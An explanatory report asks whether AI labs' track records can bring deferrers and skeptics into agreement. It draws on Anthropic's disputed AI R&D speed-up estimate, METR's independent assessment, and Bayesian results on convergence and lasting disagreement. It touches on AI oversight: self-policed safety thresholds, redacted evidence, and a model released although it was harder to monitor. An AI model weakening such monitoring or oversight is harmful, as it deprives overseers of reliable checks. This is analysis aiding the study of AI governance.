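# Can a track record settle whether AI labs are trustworthy?

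## Trusting an AI lab's word, and what a track record is

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models and are commonly called AI labs. Most of what outsiders know about these models comes from the labs themselves, including test scores, when to expect the next model, and what safety teams found. This report calls people who start out giving such statements high credence deferrers, and people who start out discounting them heavily skeptics. Many people are deferrers about test scores but skeptics about safety.

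Many of the labs' claims are now old enough to judge. A claim, whether a result, a forecast or a promise, is resolved once people can judge whether it was true or fulfilled. A source's track record is the list of its resolved claims and their outcomes. The labs' track records keep growing, and both groups can read them. If both groups reason well, should these records bring their views closer together?

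### A factor of two

How much AI speeds up a lab's own research is one question on which trusting the lab's word differs from relying on its track record. In an August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, a doubling of the pace of progress that AI plausibly caused crosses a warning threshold. Anthropic added that it was less confident in its assessment of the speedup than before, because its best internal tests were struggling to keep up with the models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

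At that point, outsiders had little to go on in deciding whether to believe the figure. From August 12 to October 29, staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. In November they published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current speed-up. They also read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated one of Anthropic's leading indicators at 1.97. METR concluded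 that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story.

That helped but did not settle the question. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the evidence that remains public is weak. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Readers who did not want to take Anthropic's word now have to rely on METR's account of evidence that Anthropic supplied and that they mostly cannot see.

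The number matters a good deal, first of all for forecasts. In August, the AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI will develop, published a forecast. Even its most aggressive version put the chance that progress would be running at least 1.7 times faster in November 2026 below 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derived exactly 1.7 from METR's findings. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and they name METR's report as the biggest reason.

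Regulation also relies on the labs' word, because the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. Anthropic therefore judges for itself whether it has met a threshold that it set. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has; Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold with the models it had in mid-July, a month before it published the claim that it had not.

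On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. He gave AI's growing role in building its successors as a main reason. Four leading US companies endorsed a possible pause that weekend, and critics responded within days. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, an analysis for the news site Axios, Olson (2026) argued that the obstacle was trust, because hardly anyone believed the companies that were asking.

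### What a lab can claim, and what "trustworthy" can mean

Anthropic's factor of two and its account of "Model 2" are both statements about internal matters that outsiders cannot examine unless the company lets them. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had a model apparently stronger than its best public one, that its staff used it heavily and that it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If the company had said nothing, few outsiders would have known that it had left anything out.

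Published results are much easier to test. A benchmark score for a model the lab sells is a checkable claim, one that outsiders can test, because anyone who buys access can rerun the benchmark. Checking a forecast mostly means waiting. According to *Monday AI Radar 23*, Anthropic expects to be able to fully automate AI research as soon as early 2027, and OpenAI expects to do so by March 2028. Neither date has come, and judging the forecasts may take longer still. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research expects this to be slow if labs keep their strongest systems in-house.

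Promises are about what the lab itself will do, and some are much easier to check than others. Outsiders can check a pledge with a date once that date arrives, but they can't show that an undated one, such as "AI will cure cancer," has been broken, because it may only be late. Some promises also depend on the lab's statements about its own internal work. For example, Anthropic's scaling policy is triggered by a number that only Anthropic can compute, so outsiders have to decide whether to believe that number before they can tell whether the company is keeping its promise.

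"Trustworthy" is also ambiguous. Someone who calls a lab trustworthy may mean that its people are honest, in that they say what they believe and don't arrange true sentences to mislead. They may mean that its people are competent, so that what they believe tends to be right. Or they may mean that its people keep their word. A lab can do well on one of these and badly on another, and arguments about trust often go wrong because each party has a different meaning in mind.

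METR's reviews of Anthropic show the difference between a complaint that bears on honesty and one about the quality of an argument. The complaint about the August report bears on honesty, because METR's point was that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", though nobody accused the company of writing a false number. The complaint about the previous report, from February, was about the argument. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, and METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, a criticism that can apply to a completely sincere author.

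Sincerity also doesn't settle how much power a lab's leaders should have. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted by Olson, was sure Amodei was sincere in proposing new regulation, but he noted that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business and objected to letting a few people control intelligence at all.

### The deferrers' case

Few people would say they defer to AI labs, but the argument for doing so has able defenders, including Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), criticizes people who were surprised by METR's findings. Staff at the labs had been saying loudly that what they could see internally pointed to fast progress, but outsiders discounted this. Ryan Greenblatt, an independent-minded researcher outside the labs, had expected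 a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. METR's findings then supported the insiders' account. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who now has to revise their views a lot was making a mistake before.

The same pattern appears in a smaller number that outsiders had good reason to distrust. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. The AI Futures Project considered that figure in August, and Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, estimated a twofold speed-up for coding. This was partly because a METR study had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. By October, the staff figure had risen to about 12.

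Cotra shows how the figure of 12 could be consistent with METR's figure of 2. Progress in capabilities comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double in speed. Better algorithms depend in turn on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these two inputs equal weight, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Cotra calls this very uncertain. The 12 comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, so the match is only suggestive.

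Deferrers also argue from candour. Mowshowitz was at first skeptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind on reading the August one, because the company had volunteered alarming things it had no duty to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he counts this moderately in the company's favour, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". His judgment depends heavily on that condition, which is hard to test from outside.

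The evidence that insiders saw the speed-up coming is fairly strong, though METR worked from Anthropic's data, and the low end of its range, 1.1, would suggest that Greenblatt was right. It is mainly evidence of competence in one subject. Mowshowitz believes the labs about speed but would still like Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

### The skeptics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, argued the other side in September. *Sam Altman says trust me* (Marcus, 2026) responds to television clips of three public figures, including Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Marcus recalls an interview from three years earlier in which a reporter asked why people should trust Altman, and Altman replied that they shouldn't. The rest of his argument is that OpenAI is under pressure because it is burning cash and needs more, and that it released its model GPT-6 Astra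 even though the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. He writes that letting such companies make their own safety decisions is like letting cigarette companies make theirs.

Marcus discounts alarm as much as reassurance, since the same post dismisses the more frightening predictions about AI as speculation. Others explain why a lab might want to sound the alarm. David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have pointed out that a slowdown negotiated by the leading labs could freeze their lead in place. Administration officials call the push "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry writes its own rules. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) adds the coming elections and stock listings as possible motives. Anthropic replied that it has been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI replied that it had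 recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Skeptics also discount the word of outside evaluators. Olson notes that many safety organizations employ former lab staff and accept free use of the labs' models, and that Anthropic's critics regard its ties to METR as disqualifying. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though it does accept access and free usage. Such skeptics would give METR's November report much less weight than Mowshowitz does.

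Skeptics can also cite Amodei on undelivered promises. He wrote in August that the fairest criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, also reports his remark that most people find talk of curing cancer deceptive, and that only curing it will work. An OpenAI employee doubted that even a cure would work, replying that drug companies constantly deliver advances and remain among the least trusted firms. She expected people to judge AI companies not only on results but also on factors such as pricing, access, lobbying and opacity.

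Amodei's admission is evidence of honesty but also of a failure to deliver, so each camp can quote it. The argument from motive has its own weakness, because it can explain a lab's reassurances as protecting sales and its warnings as seeking rules that suit it. The simplest version, in which labs hype their progress, fits poorly with Anthropic's August figure, because METR found that the company had understated its progress. A skeptic can answer, perhaps correctly, that a company approaching its own safety threshold has reason to understate the number. But if the theory predicts either statement equally well, neither is evidence for it, and the skeptic's confidence comes from something else.

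### How one claim should move a belief

Bayesian updating, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, makes that last point exact. It starts from a prior, which is what a person believes before seeing the evidence. Priors are easiest to handle as odds, so someone who thinks a lab is as likely to be trustworthy as not has odds of 1 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the lab is trustworthy divided by its probability if the lab is not.

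Suppose a trustworthy lab keeps 90% of its claims and an untrustworthy one keeps 60%. A kept claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and a broken one has a ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If the odds that a lab is trustworthy start out even, one kept claim raises them to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%, and one broken claim lowers them to 1 to 4, or 20%. A broken claim is stronger evidence because trustworthy labs seldom break claims, whereas both kinds of lab keep most of theirs. Offsetting one broken claim takes between three and four kept ones, since the broken claim divides the odds by 4, while three kept claims multiply them by about 3.4 and four by about 5.1.

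Now give the same evidence to a deferrer who starts at 90% and a skeptic who starts at 20%.

| Starting belief that the lab is trustworthy | After one kept claim | After one broken claim | Chance, at the start, that the next claim holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (deferrer) | 93% | 69% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 20% (skeptic) | 27% | 6% | 66% |

The last column is reliability, the probability that a given kind of claim from a given source holds up. It is the average of the 90% and the 60%, weighted by how likely the person thinks each sort of lab is. The two people in the table are 70 points apart on whether the lab is trustworthy but only 21 points apart on whether to believe its next claim, so people can disagree much more about a lab's character than about any one statement it makes.

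A single claim barely narrows the 70-point gap between the deferrer and the skeptic, to 66 points if the lab keeps the claim and 63 if not. The deferrer's odds are 36 times the skeptic's both before and after, because both people multiply their odds by the same number. Convergence, the shrinking of the gap between two people's beliefs as they see the same evidence, requires a record long enough to push both of them towards the same end of the scale.

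The deferrer and the skeptic also have to record the same outcome. Anthropic wrote in August that the speed-up was below two, and one of its own indicators was at 1.97. A deferrer might mark that claim as kept, because 1.97 is less than two. A skeptic might mark it as broken, because METR thought it gave readers the wrong idea. If both had started at even odds, the deferrer would now be at 60% and the skeptic at 20%.

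## The argument that a growing record should bring the two sides together

Suppose the deferrer and the skeptic do record the same outcomes, and have many to go on instead of one. Two classical results in probability theory then imply that their views should end up close together, almost regardless of where they started.

### Savage on learning the truth

Savage (1972, first published in 1954) proved in *Foundations of Statistics* that a person who sees enough outcomes is "almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth" about which hypothesis on a list is correct. The proof assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true and that the person gives it some chance from the start. The hypotheses must give the outcomes different probabilities, because otherwise the outcomes carry no information about which is true. The outcomes must also be independent once the hypothesis is fixed, so that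 a kept claim makes the next one more likely to be kept only by being evidence about what kind of lab this is.

The proof works with odds, as in the previous section. The odds after a long record are the prior odds multiplied by all the likelihood ratios, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Savage showed that when the odds are for the true hypothesis against a false one, the logarithms of the likelihood ratios are positive on average, and the sum of many such terms grows without limit. The prior odds contribute only a fixed amount, so the evidence eventually outweighs them.

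The lecture notes of the economist Annie Liang, Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, give a formula for the simplest case. Each signal points to the truth with probability q, which is more than a half. If someone starts by giving hypothesis A the probability p, and then sees d more signals for A than against it, the new probability is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × ((1 − q)/q)^d).

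With q at 0.75, each extra signal for A divides the second term in the denominator by three. If A is true, d keeps growing in the long run and the probability goes to 1 whatever p was, unless p was zero. Savage writes that if someone regards an event as virtually impossible, "no evidence whatsoever can lend it credibility".

This seems to describe the dispute about labs fairly well. The hypotheses are that a lab is trustworthy and that it is not, and the outcomes are its resolved claims. Both sides would expect more of those claims to hold up if the lab is trustworthy. Even people who strongly distrust the labs seldom think that a trustworthy lab is impossible.

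### Blackwell and Dubins on agreeing about the future

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who watch the same endless sequence of outcomes, each starting with their own probabilities for how the whole sequence might go. The outcomes need not be independent, but the two people must agree on what is possible, meaning that whenever one gives an event a probability of zero, so does the other. (Mathematicians call this absolute continuity.) As the shared record grows, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero, and both people are certain in advance that this will happen. The statistician Giovanni Parmigiani, in slides for a memorial conference, wrote that all rational "(and not too opinionated)" people will agree given enough common data (Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell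 to Bayesian Decision Theory*).

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, gives examples of what counts as too opinionated. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it does so 75% of the time, they will stay 45 points apart however many flips they see. In a subtler case, one person gives some probability to every rate from 0 to 100%, and the other only to rates below 50%. Their opinions converge if the true rate is below 50% but never do if it is above. A skeptic who was sure that no lab keeps more than half its claims would be in the second person's position. Watching a lab that keeps 80% of its claims, the skeptic would settle just under 50%, while an open-minded observer would settle at 80%.

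The theorem seems to fit lab claims well because most outcomes that outsiders can check are public. The two groups start from different priors, but neither has a private record of outcomes.

The theorem establishes agreement only about future outcomes. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) point out in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* that agreeing on how often a signal will appear is different from agreeing on what causes it. Two people could expect a lab to keep the same share of its promises and still disagree about whether its leaders are honest.

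### Two people and one record

The theorems concern the very long run, so a numerical example helps show what happens over a shorter one. Suppose the deferrer and the skeptic each want to estimate a lab's reliability on some kind of claim. Neither knows it, so each spreads belief over all the values from 0 to 1. A standard way to represent that spread is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and gives a reliability of p a weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a+b). It is popular mostly because it is easy to update. Each kept claim adds one to a, and each broken claim adds one to b. Someone who starts at Beta(a, b) therefore reasons as if they had already seen a kept claims and b broken ones.

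The deferrer starts at Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.8, and the skeptic at Beta(2, 8), with a mean of 0.2. Both then see the same n claims resolve, and the lab keeps k of them. The deferrer's estimate becomes (8+k)/(10+n) and the skeptic's (2+k)/(10+n). The gap between the two estimates is 6/(10+n), whatever the value of k.

| Shared outcomes | Gap | Deferrer and skeptic if the lab keeps 70% | Deferrer and skeptic if the lab keeps 30% |
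|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.75 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.72 and 0.62 | 0.38 and 0.28 |
| 110 | 0.05 | 0.71 and 0.66 | 0.34 and 0.29 |

Ten outcomes halve the gap because they count as much as the ten imaginary claims each person started with. People who start out more confident take longer to converge. A deferrer at Beta(80, 20) and a skeptic at Beta(20, 80) also start at 0.8 and 0.2, but they need 100 outcomes to halve the gap and 1,100 to reduce it to 0.05.

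The table shows the gap between the two sides' best estimates, and other disagreements shrink more slowly. If the lab kept its word in 35 of the 50 outcomes in the table's 50-outcome row, the two estimates are only ten points apart. But the deferrer puts the chance that the lab's true reliability is above two thirds at about 80%, while the skeptic puts it at about 20%. QuantEcon found the same lag in a simulation with an optimist at Beta(8, 1), a skeptic at Beta(1, 8) and a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, they were about one point apart on the next flip but still differed by 23 points on some events in the coin's future. So a deferrer and a skeptic could agree about a lab's next claim long before they agreed on whether the lab meets a standard that a regulator might set.

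### How many claims it takes to convince a skeptic

The Beta example is about reliability. For trustworthiness, we can return to the two kinds of lab in the previous section, where a trustworthy lab keeps 90% of its claims and an untrustworthy one keeps 60%. Suppose the lab is trustworthy, and a skeptic starts out giving that a probability of 10%. How many resolved claims would raise the skeptic's probability to 95%?

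A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1, so the record has to multiply the odds by 9 × 19, or 171. The natural logarithm of 171 is 5.14. A kept claim multiplies the odds by 1.5, which adds 0.405 to the logarithm, and a broken one multiplies them by 0.25, which subtracts 1.386. A trustworthy lab keeps nine claims in ten, so the average claim adds

0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.226.

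Dividing 5.14 by 0.226 gives 22.7, or about 23 claims. The 0.226 is the average that Savage, in his proof, calls the information in an observation.

Luck matters a good deal with only 23 claims. If the lab keeps 21 of them, the skeptic ends up 97% confident that it is trustworthy, but if it keeps 20, the skeptic is only 85% confident. A trustworthy lab has roughly a 59% chance of keeping enough of the 23 to bring the skeptic to 95%. It would take about 40 claims to raise that chance to 90%.

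The number of claims a skeptic needs depends much more on the rates at which labs keep their claims than on where the skeptic starts. A skeptic who starts at 1% needs about 33 claims, and one who starts at one in a million needs about 74, because each tenfold drop in the starting odds adds only about ten claims. If an untrustworthy lab would keep 75% of its claims instead of 60%, the skeptic who starts at 10% needs 71 claims, and if it would keep 85%, about 470. A dishonest company that is careful about the claims people can check is therefore very hard to tell from an honest one by counting kept claims.

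The same arithmetic can also lower trust in a lab. If a deferrer starts at 90% and watches an untrustworthy lab, their confidence will fall to 5% after about 17 claims on average. That is fewer than 23 because an untrustworthy lab breaks claims often, and each broken claim shifts confidence more than a kept one.

### What follows if the argument is right

Priors matter less as evidence accumulates, which statisticians call "washing out." In the Beta example, nearly all of the initial disagreement comes from the priors, but after 110 outcomes the record accounts for nearly all of what either person believes. If people still disagree strongly after a long shared record, their different priors can't explain it unless they started out close to certain.

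Refusing to change one's mind whatever the record shows is therefore also a mistake. Savage showed that people can foresee that they will eventually be convinced. A skeptic who gives a lab even a 10% chance of being trustworthy, and who thinks trustworthy labs keep more of their claims, is already committed to being won over by a long enough good record. Refusing to be won over contradicts those probabilities. A deferrer who would explain away any number of broken promises makes the same mistake. It is reasonable to move slowly, though, since one kept claim should raise the skeptic's estimate only from 10% to 14%.

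The two sides also don't have to get closer at every step. Suppose a deferrer who is 99% confident that a lab is trustworthy and an undecided person at 50% both see the lab break a promise. The deferrer drops to 96% and the undecided person to 20%, so the gap between them grows from 49 points to 76, although both have updated correctly. The deferrer's confidence falls sharply only after several more broken promises.

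The argument doesn't show which side will have to change its view. If the labs break most of their promises, it implies that the deferrers will come to agree with the skeptics. In the table above, the deferrer who sees a lab keep 30% of 50 claims ends up at 0.38, much closer to the skeptic's starting point than to the deferrer's own.

Each side tends to expect the other to move, which is what they should expect if they reason well. Liang presents a result by the economists Kartik, Lee and Suen showing that if two people agree that a kept claim is better news than a broken one, each expects more evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. Just before one claim resolves, the 20% skeptic from the previous section expects the 90% deferrer to be at about 85% on average afterwards, while the deferrer expects the skeptic to be at about 24%. Liang notes that only one of them can be right.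 But these expectations give both a reason to want more of the labs' claims checked.

Savage wrote that evidence brings people to similar opinions, but not necessarily the same ones. In the two-type example, when the skeptic has reached 95%, a deferrer who started at 90% is above 99.9%. Savage also pointed out that however many observations people plan in advance, some pairs of people will probably still disagree at the end, even though neither is extreme in any precise sense.

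### Four assumptions

The argument depends on four things being true of the labs' records.

1. There are enough independent cases. Twenty-three is a number of separate tests, and a lab can publish many results that stand or fall together. Suppose it reports ten benchmark scores from one testing setup, so that if the setup is sound all ten hold up. Together they are worth about as much as one kept claim, which takes the 10% skeptic to 14%. Someone who counted them as ten would go to 87%. Whether outsiders have checked enough separate claims is a matter of fact that the theorems cannot settle.

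2. Both people agree on the outcomes. In the Beta example, suppose that one claim in five is open to dispute, and that the deferrer always scores it as kept and the skeptic as broken. The gap becomes (6 + 0.2n)/(10 + n). It is 0.27 after 50 claims and 0.23 after 110, and it never falls below 0.20, however long the record gets.

3. The source stays the same. The formulas give an old claim as much weight as a new one. Imagine a lab that keeps 45 of its first 50 claims and then, under new management, keeps only half of the next 20. The deferrer now estimates its reliability at 0.79 and the skeptic at 0.71. They have come within eight points of each other, and both are more than twenty points too high about the lab as it is now.

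4. Both people share a view of what each outcome indicates. They need not attach exactly the same weight to it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that two people will expect to learn the truth and to agree, even if they disagree about how accurate the signals are, provided that each is certain of some accuracy above one half. That certainty is a lot to ask of people judging a lab, who may wonder whether a kept promise is a sign of good faith or of good public relations, and the same economists show that agreement can fail without it.

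## The argument that careful reasoners can read one record and stay apart

The convergence argument depends most on its fourth assumption, that both people agree on what each outcome indicates. In the last section's main example, everyone knew that a trustworthy lab keeps 90% of its claims and an untrustworthy one 60%. In reality nobody knows either figure. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, the published successor to their 2006 paper, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) study two people who see exactly the same outcomes and update correctly, but are unsure how often each kind of source produces each outcome. They find that even slight uncertainty of this kind can keep the two people apart forever.

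### Two readers and a 70% record

In the model, a source is in one of two hidden states, A or B, and people see an endless series of signals, each either a or b. Here A can stand for a trustworthy lab and B for an untrustworthy one, with a for a claim that holds up and b for a claim that fails. Each kind of lab has a fixed rate at which its claims hold up. Savage's theorem covers the case in which everyone is certain of both rates. Acemoglu and colleagues instead let each person be uncertain about both rates, with belief spread over every value from 0 to 100%.

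Write f_A(r) for the weight (strictly, the probability density) that someone puts on the rate r if the lab is trustworthy, and f_B(r) for the weight on r if it is not. A long record reveals the lab's actual rate, because luck averages out. The person's belief that the lab is trustworthy then settles at

1 / (1 + (π_B/π_A) × (f_B(r)/f_A(r))),

where π_A and π_B are the person's prior probabilities that the lab is trustworthy and that it isn't. This is Bayes' rule applied to a single piece of evidence, the rate itself. Once people know the rate, further claims add nothing.

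Suppose two readers both start at even odds that a lab is honest. The lenient reader thinks honest labs attempt hard things and miss perhaps three targets in ten, while dishonest ones miss most of theirs. The strict reader thinks honest labs claim only what they can stand behind, and that a careless company meets about 70% of its targets. The table gives illustrative numbers for these views. Each reader spreads the percentage in a row evenly over the rates in that row.

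| Share of claims that hold up in the long run | Lenient reader: chance for a trustworthy lab, and for an untrustworthy one | Strict reader: chance for a trustworthy lab, and for an untrustworthy one | Final belief that the lab is trustworthy: lenient, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 5%, 75% | 5%, 35% | 6%, 13% |
| 60% to 80% | 60%, 20% | 20%, 60% | 75%, 25% |
| Above 80% | 35%, 5% | 75%, 5% | 88%, 94% |

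Suppose 70% of the lab's claims hold up. The lenient reader thinks a trustworthy lab is three times as likely as an untrustworthy one to have that rate, so the formula puts the probability that the lab is trustworthy at 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. The strict reader thinks an untrustworthy lab is three times as likely to have it, which gives 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. After 100 claims, both readers are within a percentage point of these figures, and another 10,000 claims at the same rate would not bring them closer together.

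Even an endless record is weak evidence here. It triples the lenient reader's odds and cuts the strict reader's to a third. In the earlier example with known rates, each kept claim multiplied the odds by 1.5, so three kept claims changed the odds more than this whole record does.

Readers who also start from different priors can end up even further apart. A deferrer who starts at 90% and reads the record leniently ends at 96%. A skeptic who starts at 20% and reads the same record strictly ends at 8%, so the gap between them grows from 70 points to almost 90. If the skeptic reads it as leniently as the deferrer does, the skeptic rises only to 43%, still more than 50 points below the deferrer.

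### Agreeing on the next claim

The lenient and strict readers both expect 70% of the next hundred claims to hold up, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies they must, and they would offer each other the same odds on any one of them. They disagree only about what kind of lab produces a 70% record. Acemoglu and colleagues call this an identification problem. Either kind of lab could produce the same long-run rate, so a longer record cannot settle the disagreement.

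That hardly matters to someone deciding whether to believe a lab's next benchmark score, who needs only the rate. But people often want the rate in order to learn something else. The economists give the example of a researcher who reads many studies of a policy to learn what the policy will do, and has no interest in predicting what the next study will find. Likewise, people who ask whether a lab should judge for itself when it has crossed a safety threshold want to know what kind of lab it is.

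Acemoglu and colleagues think a sensible person would start to doubt the two rates if the record kept fitting neither, which is a reply to the objection that a careful reader should settle on the rates and stick to them. Suppose a reader is certain that the rates are 90% and 60%, and a lab keeps 70 of its first 100 claims. The reader will be about 500,000 to 1 against the lab, because any record below about 77% fits 60% better than 90%. If the lab goes on to keep 700 of 1,000 claims, the reader must put that down to luck, although a lab with a true rate of 60% would do that well less than once in a billion tries. The reader must also go on forecasting 60% for the next claim, however long the record stays at 70%.

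Their example is a university president deciding on a promotion. A department chair explains that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work, and the candidate has three articles in it. Five would be more impressive, but two thousand would make the president doubt the chair's description of the journal. Good news can therefore become less persuasive, or even have the opposite effect, when there is too much of it. Similarly, if every claim a lab made held up, people might wonder how it chose what to claim.

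### How little doubt it takes

The lenient and strict readers hold quite different views about labs, so it may not be surprising that they end up apart. But the paper's main theorem is about people who are almost certain and may almost agree. For any model with known rates, the economists show how to add a vanishingly small doubt about those rates so that both people are nearly sure they will never agree.

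In a version of their example, an optimist starts out two-thirds confident that a lab is trustworthy, and a pessimist one-third confident. The optimist is almost certain that trustworthy labs keep 80% of their claims and untrustworthy ones 20%. The pessimist is almost certain that the figures are 70% and 30%. Each allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong about these rates, in which case any rate is equally likely from either kind of lab. Suppose the lab keeps 80% of its claims.

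The optimist becomes certain that the lab is trustworthy. So does the pessimist at first, because 80% is much closer to 70% than to 30%, and after 30 claims the pessimist is more than 99% sure. As the record grows, though, it becomes harder to believe that the true rate is 70%. The pessimist's confidence falls to about 80% by 300 claims and to 35% by 500, because by then the pessimist thinks the one-in-a-thousand case has come up, in which the record contains no information about what kind of lab this is. The pessimist's confidence ends at one third, where it began, while the optimist is still certain.

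The paper proves that this middle period of agreement is general. People use coarse information first, and nearly identical models interpret it in nearly the same way. The finer differences between the models matter only later. The less doubt there is, the longer the agreement lasts. Acemoglu and colleagues plot a case with the same priors and the same one-in-a-thousand doubt, in which the expected gap starts growing rapidly after about 30 observations and approaches 5/9. That figure is the optimist's forecast, based on a two-thirds chance that the lab is trustworthy, which would produce a gap of two thirds, and a one-third chance that it isn't, which would produce a gap of one third.

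The optimist and the pessimist diverge much sooner when the rates they expect are further apart. If they expected 75.1% and 74.9% from a trustworthy lab, with the same doubts, they would diverge only after more than a million claims. No lab will ever have a record that long, so the theorem is a poor reason to expect disagreement between people who nearly agree on the rates. It is a better reason when their rates are ten points apart.

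Each person in the example expects to learn the truth and expects the other to miss it. Liang sets out the result that each side expects more evidence to bring the other closer, but it requires both people to know what each signal means and to know that the other knows. Without that, people can have a reason to put off settling their differences. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a buyer who thinks an asset two-thirds likely to pay 1 and a seller who thinks it one-third likely. Buying now at 1/3 has an expected gain of 1/3. But if the buyer expects to learn the truth while the seller's estimate stays at one-third, waiting gives a two-thirds chance of gaining 2/3, which is worth 4/9, so the buyer waits. Two sides in an argument about AI rules might delay a settlement for the same reason.

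### How people doubt matters as well as how much

The one-in-a-thousand case is an extreme kind of doubt, and the economists then ask which kinds keep people from agreeing. That depends on the tails of a person's beliefs, meaning how quickly the probability they give a rate falls as the rate gets further from the one they expect.

Suppose two people each start out 50% sure that a lab is trustworthy. The first expects trustworthy labs to keep 90% of their claims and untrustworthy ones 10%, while the second expects 60% and 40%. The lab keeps 90%, which is 30 points above what the second person expects of a trustworthy lab and 50 points above what they expect of an untrustworthy one. If the second person's uncertainty about these rates follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of ten points, which has thin tails, a miss of 30 points is about 3,000 times likelier than a miss of 50. The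 second person is then 99.97% sure that the lab is trustworthy, and the two agree. If the likelihood of a miss instead falls off with the square of its size, which makes the tails thick, a miss of 50 points is (30/50)², or 0.36 times, as likely as a miss of 30. The second person then stops at 1/1.36, or 74%, while the first approaches certainty.

Reducing the overall doubt makes agreement even closer in the thin-tailed case, but it doesn't help in the thick-tailed case, where the ratio stays at 0.36. Thick tails arise when someone is unsure how unsure to be, because a normal curve with an unknown spread becomes thick-tailed. Most people are in that position about what an honest AI lab's record should look like, since the industry is young and there are few labs to compare.

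The paper also covers people who insist that a higher rate can never count against a lab. Lasting disagreement is still possible for them, but it is no longer nearly certain.

### Judging a lab by one's own reasoning

The argument so far has assumed that both people know which claims held up. But nobody ever finds out whether many of the most important claims are true, such as claims about how a model would behave in an emergency that has not happened. People still form opinions about who is reliable on such questions, largely by checking whether a source's statements fit what they had already worked out for themselves.

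Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model this for political news, but the mathematics does not depend on the subject. Each period has a question whose true answer readers never see. A source reports on it, and each reader also has their own reasoning or experience. The accuracy of either is its correlation with the truth, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. Its bias is its correlation with a favoured position, after allowing for the truth. For AI labs, that position might be the reassuring one. The key assumption is that readers know their own reasoning is noisy but believe it is unbiased, when it is slightly biased.

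Readers can observe only how often a source agrees with them. That agreement has two parts:

agreement = (reader's accuracy × source's accuracy) + (reader's bias × source's bias).

A reader who assumes that their own bias is zero attributes all of it to accuracy, and divides by their own accuracy to work out the source's. The result is

trust = source's true accuracy + (reader's bias × source's bias ÷ reader's accuracy).

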